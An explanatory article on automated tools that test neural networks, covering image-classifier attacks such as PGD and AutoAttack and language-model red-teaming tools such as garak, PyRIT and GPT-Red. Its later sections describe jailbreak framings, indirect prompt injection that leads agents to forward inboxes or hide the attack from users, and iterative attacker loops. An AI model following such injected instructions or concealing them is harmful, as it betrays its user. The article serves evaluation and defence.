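# Automated vulnerability-testing tools for neural networks: what they measure and whether their findings reproduce across architectures

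## What are these tools, and what do they test?

Automated vulnerability-testing tools for neural networks generate hostile inputs for a trained network, run the network on them and report how often it fails. A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights learned from examples, instead of from rules written by a programmer. Reading the weights rarely reveals which inputs will make the network fail, so testers have to try them. The early tools attacked image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Newer ones attack language models, which produce text, and agents, which are language models that can search the web, run code or send email for a user.

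These tools usually produce a percentage. How to interpret it depends on what the test allowed the attacker to do, and it is more useful if other people get a similar figure when they repeat the test or run it on another network.

### An altered picture and a hostile prompt

An attack program can start with a photograph of a dog that a classifier labels correctly. It changes the brightness of many pixels, each by an amount too small for a viewer to notice, and chooses the direction of each change so that together they push the classifier towards a wrong label. A person still sees a dog, but the classifier now outputs "cat". The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that somebody has changed on purpose to make the network err. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, point out that the change can be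 too small to appear in an 8-bit version of the input and still fool a network that accepts 32-bit values.

Attacks on language models work through wording. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as help with writing malware, and jailbreaking means getting a model to comply anyway. One group of test prompts in NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* disguises a forbidden request as an appeal to be reminded of one's grandmother. In prompt injection, a stranger might send an email with a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, which an agent then reads while sorting the user's email. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the email instead of its user. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term "prompt injection" to chat messages in which the user tries to override rules set by the application's developer.

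### The terms of a test

The network under test is called the target model, and whatever decides whether an attack on it succeeded is called the judge. For a classifier, the judge can simply compare labels. For a language model, the judge is a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person that assesses the reply. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reference vocabulary that NIST, the US standards agency, maintains for the wider field.

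Every result presupposes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and how many tries are allowed. For images, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the permitted changes as a formula. Let g_k(x) be the score that the classifier gives to class k for image x, so that its decision is the class with the highest score. Take an image x with correct label c, a distance measure d and a number ε. The attacker may submit any valid image z with

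d(x, z) ≤ ε

and succeeds if the highest-scoring class for z is not c. The number ε is the perturbation budget. A common choice for d is the largest change to any single pixel value. In one of their tests Croce and Hein set ε to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which lets each colour value of each pixel move by about 8 steps out of 255. The goal can be narrower too: an untargeted attack needs any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

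A threat model for an agent describes a situation, because no such formula exists for "small" changes to an email or a web page. In the one Wallace and colleagues used, the attacker can alter a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of unprivileged files. The attacker cannot touch the user's configuration files and can query the target model only a limited number of times.

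The tester's access to the model matters as much as the permitted changes. In white-box testing, the tester has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would shift the output. In black-box testing, the tester sees only inputs and outputs. In *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) describe a range of grey-box cases between these two, where the attacker lacks the weights but knows the design or the training data. Wallace and colleagues call their access black-box, although their attacker sometimes received the target model's full working and word probabilities, which is more than an outsider would normally get.

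Two numbers summarise most tests. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the judge counts the attack as a success under the stated threat model. Robust accuracy, used for classifiers, is the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly when attacked within the perturbation budget. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 400 of those, its robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate is 44% if the tester counts only the images that the classifier originally labelled correctly, and 40% if the tester counts all 1,000. The attack success rate can also depend on the number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds, and in their experiments the rate rose as the attacker made more queries.

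Measured robust accuracy is also an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. A better attack may find more of them and lower the measured figure.

An architecture is the structure of a network. Convolutional networks, long the standard for images, slide small filters across a picture, while transformers relate every part of an input to every other part. A model family is a line of models from one developer that share design and training, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Nearly all well-known language models are transformers of some kind, so a test that compares Google's Gemma with Alibaba's Qwen covers two families with much the same basic architecture. A test across architectures compares networks with different structures, such as a convolutional classifier and a transformer.

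### From CleverHans to learned attackers

CleverHans, an attack library that Papernot and colleagues first described in 2016, gives researchers shared reference implementations of attacks. When two teams instead write their own code for the same attack, and one reports 90% accuracy while the other reports 60%, the first team may have a stronger model or just a weaker version of the attack, and readers can't tell which from the figures. A high score obtained with CleverHans still doesn't establish that a model is robust, because the shared attack may be too weak, although Papernot and colleagues wrote that such a score assures researchers of a robust model.

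Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) followed with *Foolbox*. They complained that implementations of the same attack often differed in many details, and that the code for most attacks was either missing or tied to one software framework. Foolbox searches for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, rather than counting failures at a fixed budget. It averages those sizes over many images, so a larger average means a more robust model. Because the true minimum is nearly impossible to find in practice, they advised running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest successful change from any of them.

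IBM released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in 2018 with defences as well as attacks. It also supported models other than neural networks, such as decision trees. Its documentation now covers adversarial examples under the name "evasion", along with poisoning (corrupting the training data), extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (recovering private facts about the training data).

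By 2020 researchers had published many defences that others then broke, often because the original tests had used badly tuned attacks. In response, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which combines three white-box attacks and one black-box attack with fixed settings, so the tester doesn't have to tune them. They applied it to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and in all but one when they used a version that needed slightly more computation. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. This is strong evidence that the worry behind CleverHans was justified, and that many good scores of the period reflected weak attacks. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible one. A model that passes may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular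 defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark and applies it to 1,024 images per model.

Language models needed other tools because a pixel budget can't be applied to a conversation. A scanner sends a stored or generated set of hostile prompts to a language model and scores the replies. Garak's developers put out an early release, version 0.9, in June 2023 and published a paper on the tool in 2024. Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024. Munoz and Minnich (2024) explain that Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, found traditional methods insufficient for systems whose answers vary from one run to the next. They add that few existing tools had grown out of practical work.

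The newest tools are language models trained to attack other models. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to produce prompts that are both effective and varied. At NVIDIA, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write attacks for a goal stated in plain language, including goals absent from its training (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, 2026). They scored its attacks on those unfamiliar goals with the garak scanner's detectors, which check replies for a given failure. GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described in July 2026, is far larger. It trained against a varied set of defending models that were training at the same time, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent OpenAI production model.

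### Who runs them, and in which versions

Developers are the most visible users of these tools. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6 and to measure the result. Microsoft announced PyRIT as a tool for security professionals and machine learning engineers. Software teams can run Promptfoo, another open-source tool, to check applications automatically. Researchers use the attack libraries to evaluate new defences.

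The evidence on auditors is more indirect. The current edition of NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* tags its tests with the risks they cover, using labels from the EU AI Act and the list of top risks kept by OWASP, a software-security organisation. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) advises buyers to check that a tool's results map to a framework their auditors know. Both suggest that suppliers expect the results to go into compliance files. Companies also resell the technology, and NVIDIA's *garak* home page says many successful products are built on the scanner.

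LF AI, part of the Linux Foundation, took over ART from IBM in July 2020. Promptfoo now belongs to OpenAI, which makes some of the models that people test with it.

| Tool | Owner or host | Latest version found | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | LF AI (Linux Foundation) | 1.20.1, July 2025 | Attacks and defences for many kinds of model |
| garak | NVIDIA | 0.18.0, current in December 2026 | Scanning language models and applications |
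| PyRIT | Microsoft | 1.2.1, current in December 2026 | Scans and scripted attacks over several turns |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 0.125.1, October 2026 | Checks on applications and agents |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | 0.3.288, November 2026 | General evaluations of models and agents |

The scanners change quickly. Agent Security Index listed garak 0.17.1 and PyRIT 1.1.0 on 9 November 2026, and less than a month later the package pages for garak and Microsoft's *PyRIT* showed the newer version numbers in the table. ART changes more slowly, and in June 2026 pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page still listed the July 2025 release as the latest.

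### Three meanings of "does it reproduce?"

Asking whether a finding reproduces can mean asking whether the same test on the same model gives the same rate, whether the same method succeeds on another model, or whether model A still ranks above model B when the test changes. The answers can differ for the same tool.

In the strict sense, a result reproduces if others get it by running the same test on the same model. A different software version can change the result, so the early libraries came with rules for comparing results across versions. Papernot and colleagues raise the first part of CleverHans's version number whenever a bug fix alters benchmark results, and tell users to compare results only between versions where that part matches. In Foolbox, a change to the second part may also affect results, so Rauber and colleagues require the first two parts to match. Both teams also ask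 users to report which attacks they ran and with what settings.

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt, so garak sends each prompt several times. The default was ten in December 2024 and is now five. garak marks a test as failed if any reply is bad. If a test has a single prompt that draws a bad reply one time in twenty, ten tries will produce at least one bad reply about 40% of the time, and five tries about 23%. An unchanged model can therefore pass more often after an update to the scanner.

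A finding carries over if it also holds on a different model. Testers can check this by replaying the old input unchanged, which is called transfer if it succeeds, or by running the attack method afresh against the new model. Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine models and replayed the attacks it had found for one model on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, yet the finished GPT-Red achieved non-trivial success rates against every model it had trained against. A method can therefore work on many targets while its individual prompts stay specific to one. Padmakumar and colleagues studied the method by training attackers against Qwen, Gemma or Mixtral (a model from the French company Mistral) and then measuring each attacker on Qwen and Gemma.

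Rankings can mislead even when every individual number reproduces. Croce and Hein divided all of a published classifier's output scores by a constant, which left its decisions unchanged because the highest score stayed the highest. A standard gradient attack was ineffective on the original but much more effective on the rescaled copy. A ranking based on that attack would rate the original as more robust, although the two label every possible image identically. In an example scan of language models in garak's documentation, an old GPT-3 variant was vulnerable to only two kinds of encoded prompt, while the newer ChatGPT was much more susceptible. The likely reason is that the older model could not decode most of the hidden instructions, in which case its better score reflects less ability and is weak evidence of its safety against plain-language attacks.

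Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, are based on comparisons of success rates that do not measure the same thing.

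## How does a tool attack an image classifier?

An attack library turns the search for an adversarial example into an optimisation problem. As before, x is the original image, now written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, c is its correct label and ε is the perturbation budget. The list of changes is δ. The tester picks a loss L, a number that rises as the classifier gets worse at recognising c. The task is then to

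maximise L(x + δ, c), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. The maximum norm, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change. The last condition keeps the result a valid image.

An attacker who wants a wrong label changes the image to raise the classifier's loss. The loss changes smoothly with the image, so the attacker can use its gradient to find changes that raise it. The label can't guide the search this way because it stays the same until the image crosses a boundary. A common choice of loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

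### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, and the sign of the score decides the label. Changing the image by δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. If no value may move by more than ε, the attacker does most damage by moving every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. All the terms then push the same way, and the score shifts by

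ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the average weight size is 0.01 and each value moves by ε = 8/255, the score shifts by about 0.96, which would take an original score of 0.5 to −0.46 and flip the label. With only three inputs of the same average weight, the score shifts by about 0.001, although each value moves just as far.

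Random noise of the same size is a much weaker test because its effects mostly cancel out. If all 3,072 weights have size 0.01 and each value moves up or down by ε at random, the typical shift is about 0.017, which is 1/55 of the shift from the deliberate attack. A classifier that handles noise well may therefore have no resistance to an attacker.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the deliberate version on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate went from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a visible change that still leaves the digits readable. For a deep network they replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss, which gives the one-step "fast gradient sign method":

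δ = ε · sign(gradient of L at x).

On a linear classifier of this kind, the method finds the worst possible change. On a deep network it only approximates that change, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found the approximation poorer than the linear account suggests, because networks were less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The linear sum still shows how thousands of small changes can have a large effect. But if the gradient changes along the way, a single large step in the first direction is crude, and it makes sense to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each.

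### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes an image to increase the classifier's loss. It is called "descent" because increasing the loss is equivalent to minimizing its negative. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for using PGD as a general-purpose test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. A run under the ℓ∞ norm goes as follows.

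1. **Start point.** The tool starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. Testers often restart it from several random points, since one climb can end on a low peak.
2. **Gradient.** The tool computes the gradient of the loss at the current image. Training a network uses the same calculation, except that training adjusts the weights and leaves the image alone.
3. **Step.** Every value moves by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so a pixel with a faint influence moves as far as one with a strong influence.
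4. **Projection.** The tool clips any value that has left the permitted range. Take a pixel at 100 on the 0–255 scale, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. After four steps upwards it stands at 108, and a fifth step would take it to 110, so the tool puts it back to 108. A pixel that began at 253 can't rise above 255.
5. **Choice of the point to return.** After repeating steps 2 to 4, the tool has visited many images and must pick one.

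Steps 2 to 4 can be written as x_new = Π(x_old + α · sign(gradient of L at x_old)), where Π is the projection. Under the ℓ2 norm, the tool steps in the direction of the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the projection moves the image back along a straight line towards the original.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench*, a comparison of 102 attack implementations, that many programs handle the fifth step by returning the last image they reached, which need not be the best one. A run can find an adversarial example and then move on to an image that is not adversarial, so the tester records a success for the defence.

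To check how good a test PGD is, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were very similar. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss, so that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

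That has held up fairly well for networks that, like theirs, are trained on attacked images, a method known as adversarial training. The later AutoAttack suite lowered the robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network from a reported 47% to 44%. But it failed as a general rule, since other defences lost 30 points or more in the same comparison. Croce and Hein attributed the failure to PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. They also found that PGD's loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so an attack with 1,000 iterations isn't necessarily stronger than one with 50.

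### A fixed budget or the smallest change

PGD is a fixed-budget attack. The tester sets the maximum perturbation size ε, and the tool searches within that limit for the δ that most increases the classifier's loss. A minimum-norm attack has no preset limit and searches for the smallest δ that makes some wrong class score at least as high as the correct one.

For the linear classifier above, the score is 0.5 and each unit of ε shifts it by ‖w‖₁ = 30.72. The smallest change that flips the classification is therefore 0.5 / 30.72 ≈ 0.016, or just over 4 steps on the 0–255 scale. Deep networks have curved boundaries between classes, so attacks can only approximate the smallest change.

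One example is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), described in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019). At the current image, FAB replaces the curved boundary with a flat one that has the same slope. It estimates the distance to each wrong class by dividing the gap between the two scores by the size of the difference between their gradients, as in the linear case. It picks the nearest class, then finds the point on that flat boundary closest to the current image and the point closest to the original, and moves to a weighted average of the two. The older DeepFool method used only the point closest to the current image, so it tended to drift further from the original than necessary.

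Once the classifier mislabels the image, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back towards the original and starts again. It repeats this cycle, keeps the adversarial example closest to the original, and finishes with a short search along the line between the two. FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the classifier's scores by a constant does not change the result.

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD is enough to test whether a classifier meets a specification at ε = 8/255, but each additional budget requires a new run. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for every image, so the tester can calculate robust accuracy at any ε from one run.

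A simple search can convert a fixed-budget attack into one that looks for the smallest change that works. In Foolbox, Rauber and colleagues compute the gradient sign once and then look for the smallest step that changes the label. Cinà and colleagues used a similar search for all the fixed-budget attacks in their benchmark, and AutoAttack's version of PGD then ranked near the top even at finding small changes. None of the benchmark's top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and no single attack found the smallest known change on every image.

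### AutoAttack's four parts

Since no one attack is best everywhere, AutoAttack runs four that fail for different reasons.

The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. Each starts with a large step of 2ε to explore the permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. The first checkpoint comes 22% of the way through the run. After halving the step, the attack resumes from the best image so far. The only setting left to choose is the number of iterations, which AutoAttack sets to 100.

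These two attacks differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, which can fail on a very confident classifier. If the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1, multiplying them all by 100 gives the second class a probability of around 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them.

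The other attack uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed to avoid the problem ("logits" are the raw scores). If the image still has its correct label, the ratio is

−(highest score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is −2/4 = −0.5 for scores of 5, 3 and 1, and it is still −0.5 for scores of 500, 300 and 100. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

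The third part, FAB, also targets nine wrong classes. The fourth, Square Attack, makes up to 5,000 queries per image and uses only the classifier's scores, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

Croce and Hein used the same attack settings for every dataset, model and norm. They had seen that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences could get the evaluation wrong, and they attributed this to the need to retune attacks for each defence. Tuning also makes the result depend on the person doing it, often the defence's inventor, who has little reason to keep looking for settings that break it. Fixed settings remove that choice and make results from different papers easier to compare. They made one exception, for classifiers with a random element. For these, they average the gradient over 20 computations and leave out FAB, because its examples lie so close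 to the boundary that slight randomness makes them fail.

Their CIFAR-10 results show why using four parts is better than using one. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at a budget of about 8/255 for the adversarially trained network from 2018 and three other defences, by Wang and Zhang, Pang and colleagues, and Xiao and colleagues.

| Defence | No attack | PGD variant, cross-entropy | PGD variant, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
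|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Wang and Zhang, 2019 | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The third classifier has no robustness, but it looks like the most robust of the four when tested only with the cross-entropy attack. On the fourth, FAB found nothing, while the gradient-free attack did better than all the gradient attacks. The DLR version was the most dependable overall. Across the 49 non-random classifiers in the study, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, whereas the cross-entropy version was once 89 points behind.

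People still had to choose the four attacks, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaced that choice with a program that assembles the set automatically. The same paper describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models that lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its best known accuracy under any attack.

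### Attack bundling

The last column of the table is lower than any single attack's result in three of the four rows, because AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its attacks breaks it. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this attack bundling. Papers had often listed an error rate for each attack and quoted the highest as the worst case. If attack A defeats half of the images and attack B defeats the other half, the highest single rate is 50%, but the worst case is 100% because an attacker can try both.

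In bundling, the tester takes the worst result for each image before averaging. With 100 attacks that each defeat a different 1% of the images, the error rate would be 100% under bundling and 1% under the old method. Real attacks overlap far more than this. On Wang and Zhang's classifier, bundling lowered accuracy from 29.1% under the best single attack to 26.9%.

Restarting PGD from several random points is also a form of bundling, with each restart counting as a separate attack. An attacker who only wants errors can save computation by stopping work on an image after the first success.

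Reporting a bundled rate means assuming that the attacker can try every attack before submitting an image. That is realistic for someone with a copy of the model, who can test the attacks in private and submit only the one that works. It is less realistic in two cases Goodfellow raises, when the attacker has only a few seconds to alter an unpredictable image or when the service bans accounts that send suspicious inputs. The bundled rate then overstates the actual threat, but it is still the right measure of the classifier's own robustness.

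### Attacks without the model's gradients

In black-box testing, the tool needs another way to find a direction. One option is to estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. Changing one value at a time takes about 3,000 queries for a single step on a 32-by-32 colour image, and far more on a large photograph. Attackers have found ways to use fewer queries, but the number needed is still the main constraint.

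Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. As Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) explain in *Square Attack*, it is a random search that keeps whatever helps:

- The tool first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each pushed to the edge of the budget in a random direction.
- It picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, pushes the whole square to the upper or lower limit.
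- It queries the classifier. If the correct class has lost ground to its nearest rival, the change stays, and otherwise the tool discards it.
- It repeats this with squares that get smaller on a fixed schedule, and stops at the first wrong label.

Throughout the attack, the method changes almost every pixel by the maximum amount allowed, as the strongest ℓ∞ attacks usually do by the time they finish. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier attack of its kind.

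Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because of how convolutional filters process an image, and they found that convolutional networks are especially sensitive to the stripes. A transformer might be less sensitive to these patterns, which would make the same 5,000 queries a weaker test.

Some services return a label but no scores. The attacker can then start with an image that the classifier gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original image, undoing any step that restores the correct label. Foolbox includes one such attack, the Boundary Attack, and Rauber and colleagues report that it finds changes as small as those found by the best gradient-based attacks.

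An attacker can also train or download a substitute model that does the same task as the target, run a white-box attack on it and submit the result to the target, hoping that the attack transfers. Foolbox can also combine the two models, taking gradients from the substitute and predictions from the target, so that it checks each candidate image on the target itself. Substitutes reduce the number of queries, but as Andriushchenko and colleagues note, comparisons of query counts leave out the resources needed to train them. Transferred attacks also tend to be weaker than white-box attacks: the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 64% accuracy against transferred attacks and 46% against white-box ones.

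The simplest black-box testers sample at random. *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks* (Downing and Bultan, 2025) samples images from the outer surface of the permitted region under the ℓ2 norm, because larger changes are more likely to cause errors. The tool can move impossible pixel values back into range, and it ignores places where the regions around two differently labelled images overlap, because the correct label there is unclear. It tests many images together and counts both the total errors and the distinct kinds of confusion, such as dog for cat or dog for rabbit. For a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, a random direction is typically about 55 times less effective than the best one, so finding an error by random sampling is much more informative than finding none.

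### Testing for unused neurons

All the methods so far start from an image and look for a nearby failure. Coverage-guided testers address a problem familiar to software engineers, that a test suite may never run the code that contains a bug. Engineers measure the share of code that their tests execute. That measure doesn't work for neural networks. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that a single random input could execute 100% of the code while activating less than 10% of the neurons.

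Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. If a network has 10,000 neurons and the tests activate 3,000 of them, coverage is 30%.

DeepXplore needs several networks that do the same job and a starting image on which they agree. It follows a gradient, as PGD does, to change the image so that one chosen network's label changes while the others' labels stay the same. At the same time, it tries to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. The user limits how the image may change, for example to lighting only. In one case, a self-driving network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, when DeepXplore darkened the image.

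The tool checks each network's output against the others', so nobody has to label the new images. It can therefore test changes much larger than a small ε would allow. However, it misses errors that all the networks share, because those produce no disagreement. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on five datasets and found thousands of errors. Coverage was 34.4% higher than with the same number of random inputs and 33.2% higher than with adversarial examples.

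Higher coverage is useful only if it helps find more faults, and most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that ran alongside it. That is a fair criticism of DeepXplore, since one of its two aims is to cause errors directly. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that increasing coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural images.

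Correlation studies reached similar conclusions. In one check, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and compared their coverage, using a more elaborate measure called sign-sign coverage, with their share of adversarial examples. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial examples. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of how many faults a test set will reveal.

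Defenders of coverage reply that it is meant to find different faults rather than more faults. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the central idea is that neuron states which ordinary inputs rarely produce are more likely to accompany errors on unusual inputs. A count of adversarial examples would not measure the variety of faults, because 1,000 near-identical failures score as highly as 1,000 different ones. A replication study, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), gives the defenders some support. Gradient attacks found more failures than coverage-driven tools did, but retraining on the gradient attacks' examples did not repair the faults that the coverage-driven tools had found. The coverage-driven tools therefore find failures that PGD misses. It is less clear whether coverage is the reason, because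 these tools also make different kinds of changes to the image.

A 2023 criterion called NLC was meant to repair neuron coverage by measuring whole layers instead of single neurons. Its inventors judged it the only criterion to meet all eight of their design requirements, but *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) concluded that it does not qualify as a coverage criterion. Researchers have also applied neuron coverage to language models, where the amount of computation becomes an obstacle. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out sign-sign coverage because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of neurons. On present evidence, a high coverage figure is no reason to trust an image classifier, but a coverage-guided tool is worth running for the particular failures it finds.

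## How does a tool attack a language model or an agent?

A language model reads its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An image attack adds up thousands of tiny changes, such as moving a pixel value from 100 to 101, but tokens can't change by tiny amounts. An attack on text has to replace whole tokens, and each replacement can change what the sentence means. The number of possible inputs is also enormous, since a list of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different passages of 20 tokens.

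Scoring is also harder than for a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong. A model asked for malware may refuse, write working malware, or write code that doesn't run, and a judge has to read the reply to tell which. The verdict also depends on what the system's operator has forbidden. garak's developers at NVIDIA argue that producing some kind of output isn't a security failure if the model has no policy against it.

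Agents are easier to judge in one respect, because a program can check whether the agent took a given action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people tried to hijack agents. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. Code checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read. A language model then scored the agent's final answer, mainly on whether it hid the attack from the user.

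Replies also vary between runs, because a language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Wallace and colleagues' attacker sent one input five times, and the target gave the same answer four times and a different one once. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and many of the attacks did not work reliably.

### Gradient-guided search over tokens

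A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, so a tester who has the weights can still compute a gradient and use it to estimate which replacement tokens would make the desired reply more likely. The estimate is rough because gradients are reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token can change its numbers a lot. The program therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then runs the model on them, keeps the best one and repeats the process. The best-known method of this kind, GCG (2023), optimises a string of tokens that follows the request.

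Wallace and colleagues write that such methods often need the model's weights and many queries, and that their results don't transfer easily to new models or settings. In 2024, garak's developers had called the same attacks highly transferable. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish their weights, so most tools for language models use only prompts and replies.

### A scanner with stored prompts

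garak works like a network scanner, which sends packets to a computer and analyses what comes back. It has five main parts:

- The generator is garak's connection to the target, which can be a hosted model, a local one or any program that returns text.
- A probe holds the prompts for one kind of weakness and may send thousands of them in a run.
- A buff alters the prompts on the way, for instance by paraphrasing or encoding them.
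- A detector scores the replies.
- The harness chooses the probes, passes each reply to the right detectors and records the results.

One probe tests whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist. A criminal could publish malicious code under an invented name, and programmers might install it. The detector looks up each package in the public registry and counts a missing name as a failure. Few detectors have such a clear test. For one family of jailbreaks, the detector searches the reply for phrases that usually appear when the jailbreak works, so it misses replies that comply in other words. For toxic or misleading text, garak uses trained classifiers instead.

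Stored prompts become less effective over time because developers can train their models to refuse them. garak therefore includes a small attack model that responds to the target's replies. Its developers trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, on conversations in which people had got a model to produce toxic text. The share of toxic replies ranged from 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model, to 1.0% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 2.9%, but with at most 100 replies per model, the difference from GPT-3.5 is about two replies. The attack model's training conversations were public and widely used in safety training, so many targets had probably already been trained on them. garak saves its successful attacks so that users can retrain the attack model on newer material.

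NVIDIA's researchers wrote in 2024 that treating garak's results as a benchmark would be pointless because each user can configure a run differently. They intended the tool for exploring a model's weaknesses alongside human testers. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) addresses users who want a quicker answer, such as a team that has just released an internal chatbot and needs to know whether anyone can jailbreak it.

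### Loops of attacker, target and judge

A scanner that follows a fixed list learns nothing from a refusal. Many newer tools use a loop instead:

1. The tester states a goal, and an attacker model writes a prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. A judge, often another language model, scores how far the reply meets the goal.
4. The attacker reads the reply and the score, then writes a new prompt. The loop ends when the score is high enough or the attacker runs out of tries.

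Square Attack searches images in much the same way, but here a model proposes the changes and a judge supplies the score, so wrong scores can misdirect the whole search.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes several variants. PAIR refines a prompt over successive rounds. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) explores several versions at once and drops the weak ones. Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation that begins harmlessly and gradually moves towards the goal.

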